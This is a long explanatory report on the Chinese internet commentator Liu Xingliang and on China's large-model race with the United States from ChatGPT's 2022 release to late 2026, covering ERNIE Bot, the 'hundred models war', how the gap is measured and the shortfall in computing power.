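# Liu Xingliang on ChatGPT and China's large-model race

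## Who Liu Xingliang is and where he comments

Liu Xingliang (刘兴亮) is a Chinese internet commentator who writes columns, posts on the microblogging site Weibo and produces a video show about technology, all for a general audience. Since the end of 2022, the biggest subject in his field has been large models (大模型), the type of AI system behind the American chatbot ChatGPT, and the race between Chinese and American companies to build better ones. Baidu, China's leading search company, presented ERNIE Bot, its competitor to ChatGPT, in March 2023. Dozens of Chinese companies and institutes released their own models that year, a rush known in Chinese as the "hundred models war" (百模大战).

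Liu is a populariser and industry analyst, and no job on his published CV involved building a model. His commentary is therefore evidence of what a Chinese audience heard about the large-model race, but much weaker evidence of how good any model was.

Nearly all the biographical detail about Liu comes from *刘兴亮*, an undated entry on a website for booking speakers. Users upload the text and the site disclaims responsibility for it, so Liu or an agent may well have written the entry, which reads like publicity. It lists a lecture on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that became world-famous in January 2025, which suggests the entry was written or updated around then or later.

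Some of the entry's dates do not fit together. It says Liu was born in 1978 and received his bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering from Southwest Jiaotong University in 1996, when he would have been about eighteen. He probably enrolled in 1996. Four years for the bachelor's degree and three for a master's would then end in 2003, the year the entry gives for his postgraduate degree in computer applications. This is a guess, and no university page has turned up to confirm it.

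According to the same entry, Liu heads the research institute of DCCI (Data Center of China Internet), a firm that studies the Chinese internet. He also sits on an expert committee on the economics of information and communications at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees China's telecoms and internet companies, and appears as a guest commentator on the finance channel of CCTV, the state broadcaster. Before that he was vice president of a consultancy, Dadu Consulting, and president of two other firms, Internet Lab and Hongmai Software. These positions are plausible for someone in his line of work, but none has independent confirmation, and they come from a page whose purpose is to sell lectures. Even if the entry is right about the committee seat, the role is advisory, and it would be a mistake to read Liu's opinions as the ministry's.

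Liu founded the media outlet Liu Xingliang Time (刘兴亮时间), and his video show is called Liang San Dian (亮三点). The show's title plays on the last character of his name, which also means "bright" or "to show", so it reads roughly as "Liang makes three points". The entry gives no audience figures for either.

Searches, mostly in Chinese, have found no dated post, video, column or press quotation in which Liu discusses ChatGPT, ERNIE Bot or the gap between China and the United States in AI. The searches were far from exhaustive, and his Weibo feed and the episodes of his show may have plenty on all three. He shares his name with a biomedical researcher, which can confuse searches in English. China Pharmaceutical University's *刘兴亮* (2025) covers that researcher's work on autoimmune inflammation and polymer chemistry.

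Liu's books suggest that he is a generalist who takes up each new technology as it reaches a business audience. In 2009 he published on the future of the internet and China's economic transformation, and edited a volume of advice for entrepreneurs. He followed these with books on artificial intelligence in 2015, start-ups and sharing in 2017, blockchain in 2019, short video in 2020 and robots in 2021. The lectures he now offers focus heavily on AI and computing power, though some still cover blockchain and livestreaming. A writer like this can be quick to notice what matters commercially, but he has little reason to stay with a subject long enough to find out whether his earlier forecasts held.

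The speaker entry lists Liu as an expert at Tencent's Tengyun think tank (腾云智库). This is relevant to his opinion of ERNIE Bot because Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, also builds large models and competes with Baidu. The entry gives no dates or terms for the role, which could be a paid post or an occasional invitation to speak, so it is hard to judge how much the title should count. Liu also co-wrote the 2020 book on short video, a handbook to WeChat's video service, but that is not evidence that Tencent paid him. The entry also lists him as founder and partner of a "New Media Angel Club". If that is an investment group, as the name suggests, its holdings would be relevant too, but the entry does not name any. It is unknown whether Liu tells his audience about any of these ties when he discusses the companies concerned.

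### What he expected of AI before ChatGPT

The best available guide to Liu's earlier thinking is 智能爆炸 ("Intelligence Explosion"), which China Machine Press published in October 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. The speaker entry leaves out the book's authors, but a notice in *图书推介* (2016), the book-recommendations page of the Chinese journal *Science and Technology Review*, lists Wang Hanhua, Liu Xingliang and Zhang Xiaoping, in that order. The notice is a blurb-like summary with no criticism of the book.

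According to the notice, the book surveys the spread of smart technology in China and divides the internet's history into four stages. The traditional internet opened a "human-machine era" and the mobile internet a "person-to-person era". An internet connecting everything opens a "machine-human era", and artificial intelligence opens the era of *zhiren* (智人). *Zhiren* is the ordinary Chinese term for *Homo sapiens*, used here as a pun because its two characters literally mean "intelligent human".

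The forecast is that machines will gradually take on human thinking, emotion, personality and ability, while humans become more like machines: too dependent on smart products, poorer in feeling and more linear in their thinking. At some critical point the two would meet in a "new humanity". The wave of smart technology would make people more likely to turn into this new humanity, and to do so sooner. The effects on industry, society and individual character would be beyond estimating.

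This differs from what "intelligence explosion" usually means in English. The mathematician I. J. Good used the phrase in 1965 for a machine that designs a better machine, which designs a better one still, until human intelligence is left far behind. The Chinese notice is about people and machines converging, and it describes no such feedback loop. It raises a cultural concern about what heavy use of clever devices does to people.

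The book's general direction looks right, since millions of people now talk to software that answers in a humanlike voice, and many rely on it heavily. But the forecast deserves only limited credit, because the notice gives no date for the critical point, and "more linear thinking" can't be measured or shown to be false. The notice also doesn't mention systems that learn from large amounts of text, which is how the change actually came, or compare China with the United States, so it provides no baseline for Liu's later view of the gap. The book has three authors, and a summary doesn't show which of them made the forecast. *Hello, Robot* (你好，机器人), which CITIC Press published in May 2021 with Liu as the only listed author, would be a better guide to what he expected shortly before ChatGPT, but no review of it has turned up.

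### What a large model is, and what ChatGPT was

A large model is a neural network, a very long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Chinese speakers often use 大模型 ("large model") to mean a large language model, which works with text, but the term also covers models that handle images and sound. The closest English term is "foundation model", which Colville describes in *Hundred Model War*, a China Media Project dictionary entry, as an application that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to particular tasks. This adaptability lets one model draft a letter, translate it and write computer code, whereas older systems needed a separate program for each task.

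A language model is first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A training procedure then compares this prediction with the piece that actually came next and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that piece more likely. After hundreds of billions of predictions, the network can continue almost any text fluently.

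However, a fluent continuation may not be a useful answer. Such a network may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI addressed this in ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People ranked different answers to the same request, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and OpenAI then adjusted the chatbot to make it more likely to give answers that the second model scored highly.

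ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. Users typed requests in ordinary language, got written replies, and could ask follow-up questions. Mackenzie (2023), in *生成式人工智能的惊人进展引发惊讶和担忧* ("Surprising Advances in Generative Artificial Intelligence Prompt Amazement—and Worries"), described OpenAI as a small but well-funded company and reported that, for many users, the program had passed the Turing test and made it obsolete. A machine passes this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, if it can converse well enough to convince people that it is human. Mackenzie added that the test is a poor definition of intelligence. The first ChatGPT illustrates why, because it could not look anything up and would state false things as smoothly as true ones.

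OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, although Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative* noted that people had ways around the restriction. Many people there would still have had to rely on someone else's account of the product, which gave commentators more influence than they would have had if everyone could use it.

### Three ways to measure the gap

People measure how far behind China is in months, test scores or computing power, and these measures can conflict. DeepSeek trained its January 2025 model on less advanced chips than its American rivals had, yet one prominent estimate soon afterwards put China only three months behind in some areas.

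That estimate came from Lee Kai-fu, a former head of Google in China who runs the Chinese AI start-up 01.AI, and appears in The Edge Malaysia's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US to three months* (2025). Lee has a commercial interest in the success of Chinese models, and his estimate applies only "in some areas". To calculate a gap in time properly, one finds when an American model first matched today's best Chinese model and counts the months since. Commentators like this measure because it is easy to grasp, but a three-month gap during fast progress can represent a larger difference in ability than a one-year gap during slow progress. The count also usually relies on public release dates, and companies may hold back finished models.

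Differences in scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, look more exact, but they depend heavily on which test is used and even on its language. HKU Business School's *中美大语言模型竞逐* ("The Sino-American Contest in Large Language Models") compared 16 models from American and Chinese companies and universities, in both English and Chinese, in the first half of 2024. In English, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo came first, followed by Gemini Pro and Llama 2, also American, and the best Chinese model was ERNIE Bot 4. The researchers noted that Chinese models do well in Chinese and may fall short in English, so a commentator who quotes only the English or only the Chinese results can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

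Press reports often treat rankings by popular vote as test results, but these rankings measure what users like, not how well a model performs on set tasks. Liang and Du (2025), in *China's AI Models Rise as Innovation Accelerates*, reported that Baidu's ERNIE had ranked second in the world for text on LMArena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and choose the one they prefer. That is a real achievement, but a rank doesn't show the margin. On LMArena's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes between two models, while a lead of five points is close to a coin toss, and either could separate first place from second. The 2025 ranking also can't be compared with the 2024 result to measure Baidu's progress, because the 2024 result came from set tasks.

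Computing power is the most physical of the measures. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of text. Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion pieces of text would therefore take roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. People measure a country's computing power by the number and speed of its chips, and American export controls on advanced chips have held China back on this measure. But a company in a country with far fewer good chips can still gather enough of them to train an excellent model.

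Computing power is also an input, and more of it does not guarantee a better model. The computer scientist Li Guojie (2025), in *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* ("Thoughts on the Path of AI Development Prompted by DeepSeek"), argued that DeepSeek had broken the superstition that heavy computing and spending were the only way forward. As signs of the shock, Li pointed to more than 100 million new users in seven days and a one-day fall of 17% in the chipmaker Nvidia's share price, which erased $589 billion of its market value. Those figures show how surprised users and investors were, but they do not show that chips had stopped mattering, since a company that learns to do more with each chip still gains from having more of them.

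## From ChatGPT's release to Baidu's ERNIE Bot, November 2022 to May 2023

In the six months after ChatGPT's release, Chinese technology commentators had to explain to their audiences what was new about it, why no Chinese company had made it, and whether Baidu's ERNIE Bot was a credible reply. Liu very probably had answers, since he needed material for his show and the speaker entry *刘兴亮* lists a Weibo award for followers' favourite technology commentator. Without a dated statement from him, nobody can yet say which side he took. The arguments he would have had to weigh are much better documented than his own views.

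### What was new in ChatGPT

The electronics-industry newspaper 中国电子报 (2023) (*China Electronics News*) reported that ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release and more than 100 million monthly users within two months.

ChatGPT's size was less remarkable than many people thought. Caixin's *China's AI Charge Part 1* (2023) gave it "a whopping 175 billion parameters" and counted Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, among the people ChatGPT had impressed. But that figure is for GPT-3, and OpenAI gave none for ChatGPT. Baidu had announced a bigger model, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, with 260 billion parameters, in December 2021, though few people outside the field noticed.

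OpenAI had added the training on human rankings. In early 2022 its researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. So the method was public for most of a year before ChatGPT came out. The remaining work was to pay people to rank answers, refine the model and let anyone use it for free.

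Chinese companies could already train very large networks, and they could read how OpenAI had made its own more useful. The question is therefore why none of them used that ability and knowledge to release a public product before OpenAI did.

### Why China did not make it first

The question was painful because China had looked so strong in AI research. Fortune (2023), citing a Stanford report, noted that Chinese institutions published the most papers in AI journals in 2021 and also led in citations. But a high total across thousands of small projects did not show that China could carry out a single expensive project like the one that produced ChatGPT.

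Jiang reported in *China's ChatGPT quandary the result of a lack of vision* that a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences blamed a lack of funding and visionary leaders. The complaint about vision is easy to make in hindsight, and it also applies to most American companies. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, but Google kept its own capable chatbot from the public.

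Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent could all afford the computing needed to train GPT-3. Nvidia's A100 chip, which went on sale in 2020, can do about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a thousand of them could do the 3 × 10²³ operations needed to train GPT-3 in about four weeks. If money was the obstacle, the problem was the companies' unwillingness to spend it on repeated experiments with no obvious product at the end, which is again a question of vision.

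The December 2022 essay *What is hindering domestic teams from researching products like ChatGPT?* starts from the size of the market. Software costs about the same to develop however many customers it has, so a company that sells across Europe and America can spread the cost further than one confined to China. The essay's example is cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn more than Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. The American companies can therefore pay developers better, hire relatively more of the best, and still have profit left for long-term research.

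This explains reasonably well where OpenAI's money came from, since Microsoft was its main backer, but it explains poorly why OpenAI got there first. By this reasoning, Google or Amazon should have beaten OpenAI, which was small and had hardly any sales. DeepSeek also later built an excellent model without a large foreign business behind it.

Other explanations blamed the Chinese government. Matsakis (2023), in *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT*, pointed out that the country's technology companies had only recently begun to emerge from a long official clampdown. Li Yuan made a broader case in a *New York Times* column on 17 February 2023. Hernández (2023), in *Why China Didn't Invent ChatGPT*, summarised the column's argument that China had once seemed about to challenge American dominance, with plentiful data, eager entrepreneurs, skilled scientists and supportive policies,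 but had since become a completely different country and fallen far behind.

The dates only partly support this explanation. The clampdown began in late 2020, when regulators stopped the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group. OpenAI had already released GPT-3 that summer, so the American lead in language models predates the clampdown. But the clampdown was at its worst in 2021 and 2022, when a Chinese company could have turned a large model into a chatbot. Research continued, as ERNIE 3.0 Titan shows, but companies may well have become less willing to risk a consumer launch.

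Content rules would have had a similar effect. Fortune reported experts' warnings that AI systems that generate text and images might violate China's internet controls, and noted that an earlier Baidu program, ERNIE-ViLG, refused to draw Tiananmen Square. An image program can reject requests that contain forbidden words, but a chatbot is harder to control because a harmless question can lead to an answer its maker didn't foresee. On 11 April 2023, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would make providers responsible for whatever their systems generate. The draft came too late to affect events in 2022, but companies already knew that the authorities would hold them responsible for what they published.

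Regulators were nervous about ChatGPT as well. Nikkei Asia reported that they had told large companies such as Tencent and Alibaba not to give people access to it. Pekingnology relayed the report without confirming it.

Political risk fits the facts better than the other explanations. China's gap was in releasing chatbots, and political risk makes it dangerous for a company to offer one to the public but doesn't make the model harder to train. Direct evidence is thin, though, because companies rarely admit to holding a product back for fear of the censors.

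US export controls on chips do not explain China's lag in 2022, though they were a popular explanation. Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October of that year, less than two months before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model early in the year, and Chinese companies could still buy the same chips during that training. The controls mattered for later models, because each new generation needed far more computing power.

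A shortage of Chinese training data is a weak explanation too. A Chinese broker's report, *“文心一言”发布，国内厂商距离复现 ChatGPT 有多远？* (2023) ("ERNIE Bot Is Out: How Far Are Chinese Companies from Reproducing ChatGPT?"), said that good labelled data in Chinese was scarce but that a model trained on English text can still write well in Chinese. This is right, since about 93% of the words in GPT-3's training text were English, and Chinese users still found ChatGPT fluent in their own language. The important shortage was of conversations with real users, which show a company where its chatbot goes wrong and which OpenAI was collecting by the million.

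The broker's report found China slightly behind in algorithms, data and computing power, but judged that all three gaps could be closed. Its optimism about computing power has held up worst. It assumed that companies with enough cash and determination could buy computing power almost freely, although the United States had stopped the sale of the best chips to China five months earlier. The report better recognized the obstacles in algorithms, warning that American companies were publishing less, which made their work much harder to reproduce. OpenAI had just released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or training data.

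### Baidu's reply

Baidu announced on 7 February 2023 that it would release ERNIE Bot in March. The next day, according to 中国电子报, Li made "leading a generational change in the search experience" a key goal for the quarter. Caixin reported that he led the effort himself and that the chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, was in charge of carrying it out.

Baidu had good reason to hurry. A person close to the company told the newspaper that search advertising brought in more than half of its earnings and paid for its other two main businesses, cloud computing and self-driving cars. Search growth had already stalled, with TikTok's owner ByteDance and shopping companies such as JD.com and Pinduoduo competing for the same users and advertisers. If people asked a chatbot instead of searching, Baidu would lose its advertising income. The newspaper also saw a chance for Baidu, which had missed ten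 years of the mobile internet, to find a new source of growth.

Doubts grew as the launch approached. Zhang (2023), in *Countdown to ERNIE*, collected sceptical Chinese press comment and cited a *Wall Street Journal* report of 9 March that Baidu employees were deeply uneasy about the rush and that some had sold their Baidu shares. One commentator predicted that ERNIE "will be an idiot". Another argued, more convincingly, that if Baidu had already owned something stronger than ChatGPT, it could hardly have kept it secret. That argument rules out a hidden superior product, but Baidu could still have built a decent imitation quickly from models it already had.

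Baidu had spent the winter trying to match the model behind ChatGPT. On 14 March, two days before Baidu launched ERNIE Bot, OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI said GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated American bar exam, while the earlier model had scored around the bottom 10%.

On 16 March Li spoke for 30 minutes in Beijing, using slides and pre-recorded video to show what ERNIE Bot could do. Only selected users could try it. Feng and Pan (2023), in *Baidu unveils China's answer to ChatGPT with no live preview*, described disappointment and a sharp fall in the share price, but noted that Microsoft and Google had avoided live demonstrations of their own chatbots. The recording alone is therefore weak evidence that ERNIE Bot was bad, though viewers could not tell how many attempts each answer had taken.

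Fortune's *Investors didn't think much of Baidu's ChatGPT-competitor debut* (2023) reported that investors wiped $3 billion off Baidu's market value, after the shares had risen almost 15% in February. The fall is weak evidence of the software's quality, because share prices reflect how results compare with investors' hopes, which had been high. The Canadian education writer Downes remarked that the shares "bounced right back up the next day", and saw no reason to care what "irrational professional gamblers" thought.

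Li said that 650 companies had signed up to use the technology, but admitted that ERNIE Bot was not ready for a public debut and that Baidu had shown it early because ChatGPT had created so much demand. The companies signed up before they could have used the finished product much, so the number reflects interest and perhaps fear of being left out.

Reports from people who used the chatbot are more useful, even when they are minor. In *My Chat with Ernie, a Chinese Chat Bot* (Moler, 2023), Cleve Moler, the mathematician who created the MATLAB programming language, asked ERNIE Bot who coined the term "embarrassingly parallel". The term describes a computing job that splits into pieces which can run side by side without exchanging results. Google Translate rendered ERNIE Bot's reply as "Who coined the embarrassing word parallel?" The chatbot had apparently broken up the phrase and repeated the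 question instead of answering it.

This is a bad answer, but a single question about English jargon is a harsh test of a Chinese chatbot, and ChatGPT had also got it wrong. Moler doesn't speak Chinese, so Google Translate may have caused some of the errors.

The broker's report fits this experience. It found ERNIE Bot weak at understanding context, reasoning logically and sustaining conversations over several turns, but good enough at writing advertising and business copy to save companies money. Brokers benefit from optimism about shares, so the report's criticisms are more believable than its praise. It also expected a flywheel effect, in which more users would give Baidu more feedback, which would improve the product and attract more users. The invitation-only release left little room for this effect because it restricted the number of users.

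ERNIE Bot was a credible first product and, according to Caixin, the first challenger to ChatGPT from any of China's technology giants. It was not as good as ChatGPT and was even further behind GPT-4. Because so few people had access, a reader would need to know whether Liu had used the chatbot or only watched the video before relying on any verdict he gave that spring.

### How far behind

ERNIE Bot launched three and a half months after ChatGPT, but estimates of how far China was behind varied widely. *The Economist* put the gap at two to three years in spring 2023. Less than two weeks after ERNIE Bot's launch, Elon Musk and many others called for a six-month pause in the development of more powerful models. About a week later, The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China's answer to ChatGPT?* suggested that six months might be all Baidu needed to catch up.

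The count of days is the least useful of these, because it treats two products as equal when one was plainly weaker. *The Economist* put China two to three years behind the newest American model, which implied that a Chinese equal to GPT-4 would arrive between spring 2025 and spring 2026. DeepSeek's January 2025 model was already better than the original GPT-4, so the estimate was somewhat too long. The six-month figure looks too short for catching up with GPT-4 and about right for catching up with the first ChatGPT. People who argued about the gap that spring often did not say which of the two they meant.

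In May 2023 Robin Li said that Baidu might catch up soon or might never catch up. This is useless as a forecast because no outcome could prove it wrong, but it contains a better idea than most of the estimates did. A follower that moves at the same speed as the leader stays the same number of months behind, and it catches up only if it moves faster or the leader slows down. Knowing how many months behind Baidu was in March was therefore not enough to predict when, or whether, it would catch up.

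The broker's report was hopeful on this question, expecting the performance of large models to converge as researchers changed jobs and ideas spread. That is plausible when the target is fixed, because reproducing a known result is easier than finding it, but much less certain when the leader keeps improving and has stopped publishing its methods. Li's public caution did not last long. Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023) reported that Baidu declared in October that it had caught up.

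## The hundred models war and the gap with the United States, 2023 to 2026

When Baidu declared in October 2023 that it had caught up, its ERNIE Bot was one of more than a hundred Chinese large models. A commentator with a business audience would be expected to say whether this rush was healthy competition or duplicated effort, who would survive it, and whether a company with money to spend should train its own model or build applications on someone else's.

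No dated statement by Liu on these questions has been found, nor any judgement of his on DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen models or Kimi, the model family from Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. It is therefore unknown whether he changed his mind about the gap, and there is no forecast of his to test. But the events themselves are well documented, and the evidence shows which kinds of forecast from 2023 would have been accurate.

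### How many models there were

In May 2023 a research institute under China's science ministry counted at least 79 Chinese large models with more than a billion parameters. By September the brokerage CLSA put the number at 130, about 40% of the world's total.

Unlike the earlier figures, the bigger ones from later years are counts of registered services. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their services with the internet regulator. CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's international channel, reported 302 registered services at the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year. Guangming Daily (2025) reported 611 by November 2025, plus 306 applications or functions in a separate register for products that run on an already registered model.

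Subtracting 238 from 302 leaves 64 registered services at the end of 2023, when there were already about 130 models. The two counts differ because a laboratory can train a model and never offer it to the public, and one company can register several services that run on the same model. The figures 79, 130, 302 and 611 therefore do not form a single growth curve, since some are counts of models and others are counts of services.

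Even the early counts were probably too high. In an interview with Wenhui Daily (2023), a Shanghai newspaper, Zhang Cheng said that a company which puts a "shell" on someone else's model and fine-tunes it has made an application, not a large model of its own. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a narrower set of examples, and it costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. Zhang wanted the term "self-developed" to require some innovation in the underlying technology. Fewer than 130 models met that standard, but nobody seems to have published a count of them.

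### Competition or waste

Xinmin Evening News (2023) ran the heading "China must build its own large models" on 3 July 2023, days before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. This was easy to justify, since OpenAI did not serve China, Washington had already restricted the best chips, and a Chinese bank or ministry could hardly depend on a model that a foreign company might withdraw. But these reasons only justify having some Chinese models, and five would have been enough.

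The better argument for having a hundred models is that nobody knew which ones would be good. Suppose each of 100 teams has a 2% chance of building a world-class model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Five chosen teams would each need about a 33% chance to match that. The case for choosing five therefore depends on whether concentrating money, chips and engineers would have raised each team's chances that much, and whether the people choosing would have picked the right teams.

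They might well have picked wrongly. In spring 2023 the obvious favourite was Baidu. *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), gave a timeline of the most important open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Of the nine on it from January 2025 to July 2026, eight come from five Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Baidu is not one of them. The timeline leaves out models whose parameters companies keep private, so it understates the importance of firms that prefer to sell access, but Baidu's absence is still evidence against picking winners early.

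Critics at the time were less impressed. TMTPost's *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days*, from June 2023, described the Chinese models as very similar, stuck at the launch-event stage and not yet fit for commercial use. The headline joked about building models with PowerPoint. The much more enthusiastic Xinmin Evening News mentioned that the field's keyword a year earlier had been "metaverse", which suggests that some companies were following fashion. Colville notes that state media promoted the idea of a hundred models from 2023, while some technology experts called it redundant and wasteful.

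Robin Li became one of those critics. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024, he said the hundred models war had wasted a lot of resources, especially computing power, and urged companies to compete on applications instead. He may have been right, even though Baidu had an obvious interest in having fewer rivals and more customers.

How much computing the rush wasted depends on the size of the models. A hundred training runs as big as GPT-3's would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ that the research group Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. On this assumption, China spread enough computing to train GPT-4 over a hundred much weaker models. But the May 2023 count included models with as few as a billion parameters. A hundred models of ten billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens, would need only about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the GPT-4 figure.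 If most of the models were that small, the serious waste was of skilled engineers' time.

DeepSeek doesn't fully support either side. It was not among the favourites, which is what supporters of having many entrants would expect. However, its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the export controls and before anyone spoke of a hundred models war. The rush probably helped Moonshot AI, which investors funded in 2023, more than it helped DeepSeek.

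Chen and Dong (2025), two legal scholars at Nankai University, described a market for general-purpose models in which many firms engage in low-level competition over similar products, while a few hold a structural monopoly over what everyone needs. If that description is right, "build applications" was sound advice for nearly every company in 2023, but bad advice for the few that became important. This makes it hard for a commentator to advise a general audience, which includes both.

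### Baidu's claim and DeepSeek's

On 17 October 2023 Li asked ERNIE 4.0 a series of questions before an audience in Beijing and said it was in no way inferior to GPT-4. Fortune China (2023), carrying a Bloomberg report, gave user totals of 45 million for ERNIE Bot and about 180 million for ChatGPT, and noted that Baidu's shares fell about 1.5% that day. These figures don't measure how the two models compare in quality. ChatGPT was also not officially available in mainland China, so the two products were hardly competing for the same users.

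The 2024 comparison by HKU Business School is closer to a test. ERNIE Bot 4 finished behind GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 in English, which counts against Baidu, but there are two reasons to be cautious about the result. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, after Li's speech, so ERNIE was compared with a newer model than the one he had named. Llama 2's high rank is also surprising, because it was generally much weaker than GPT-4. *AI Development and Innovation*, a journal paper by Li, Jiang and Liu from the same university, appears to be the fuller account. It graded models on language, knowledge of academic subjects, and safety and responsibility. Meta had trained Llama 2 to be very cautious, so its safety marks may have raised its rank.

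User votes on LMArena are a better guide to when Chinese models matched the original GPT-4. Yi-Large, from Lee Kai-fu's company 01.AI, ranked above it there in May 2024. That was fourteen months after GPT-4's release, twice as long as Baidu's claim implied.

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025 in response to OpenAI's o1, a newer type of American system. o1 writes out a long chain of working before it answers, which helps greatly with mathematics and programming. To get the same behaviour, DeepSeek trained its own base model, V3, on problems whose answers a program could check, so no person had to rank them. The model attempted each problem many times, and training made attempts that scored above the average for that problem more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

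DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on an American mathematics contest, against 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against o1's 75.7%. DeepSeek published the model's parameters, so anyone with enough hardware could rerun the tests. Outsiders could not check ERNIE 4.0 this way in 2023. Wu Yanjun (2025), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software, judged DeepSeek's models comparable to OpenAI's and attributed their importance to low training costs and open release.

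Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag without relying on a company's choice of rival. He counts back from an open-weight model's release to the release of the first public closed model to score at least as high on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For R1 the lag is 130 days, which goes back to 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1. DeepSeek compared R1 with the full o1, which had been out for 46 days, and counting from that release is also defensible.

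The same arithmetic can be done for Baidu's claim and for the best Chinese open-weight model of late 2026:

| American model | Chinese model | Lag | Basis for treating them as equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | ERNIE 4.0, 17 October 2023 | 217 days (7.1 months) | Baidu's claim |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 days (4.3 months) | Raschka, from index scores |
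| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | 64 days (2.1 months) | Raschka, from index scores |

The rows in the lag column were not measured the same way, so the drop from seven months to two is not a steady trend. The first row relies on a company's claim, and by LMArena's votes the lag would have been fourteen months. The other two rows measure the lag on the day of a major Chinese release, when it is shortest. It then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was already 93 days behind.

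Because of this sawtooth, any single figure for the lag depends heavily on its date. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out in July 2026. If no other open-weight model had beaten it before K3.1 Pro arrived in November, the lag would have passed six months. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, may have kept it lower. A commentator could honestly have put the lag at two months on 4 November and at much more the day before.

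### The gap in late 2026

On 3 December the best closed model available to the public, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index that Raschka used, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. China was therefore about three months ahead of the United States in models that people can download, but behind the American companies that keep their parameters private.

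Other measurements from the same autumn put open-weight models somewhat further behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag at about 4.4 months, using data from METR, a group that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

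In Mozilla's figures, open models also appear to be catching up with closed ones. The length of tasks open models could handle doubled every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long, a lead of 0.8 doublings, which open models would close in about eleven months at those rates. A follower can catch up only if it improves faster than the leader, a condition missing from most of the arguments of spring 2023. But these growth rates come from a few models, and one strong closed release could invalidate the estimate.

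The estimated gap may depend more on the test used than on the month of the comparison. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis from after R1's release, compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Public questions probably end up in training data, by accident or otherwise, and raise scores more than ability. If so, "about three months" is nearer the bottom of the plausible range than the middle.

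Even a single model can appear to lead or trail depending on the index. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet 字母榜 (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index for agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) but seventh on its general intelligence index.

Percentages are an even worse way to measure the gap. Shen and Dong (2026), in *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑* ("The Gap in Frontier Models Is Only 2.7%! China and the US Are Now Running Side by Side"), gave a figure that sounds like a tie. On the index that Raschka used, the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 8%. On a voting scale like LMArena's, a percentage means almost nothing, because only the difference between two scores affects the predicted votes. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink every percentage gap without changing any prediction.

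### A short lag and a large shortage of chips

A forecast that China would close the gap in computing power would have been badly wrong. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of the largest AI data centres in China, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. Without access to the site, they counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They estimated that it held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, with the combined computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

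Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. The estimate for Horinger is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. By their figures, all the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 would together have about three-fifths of Colossus 2's computing power.

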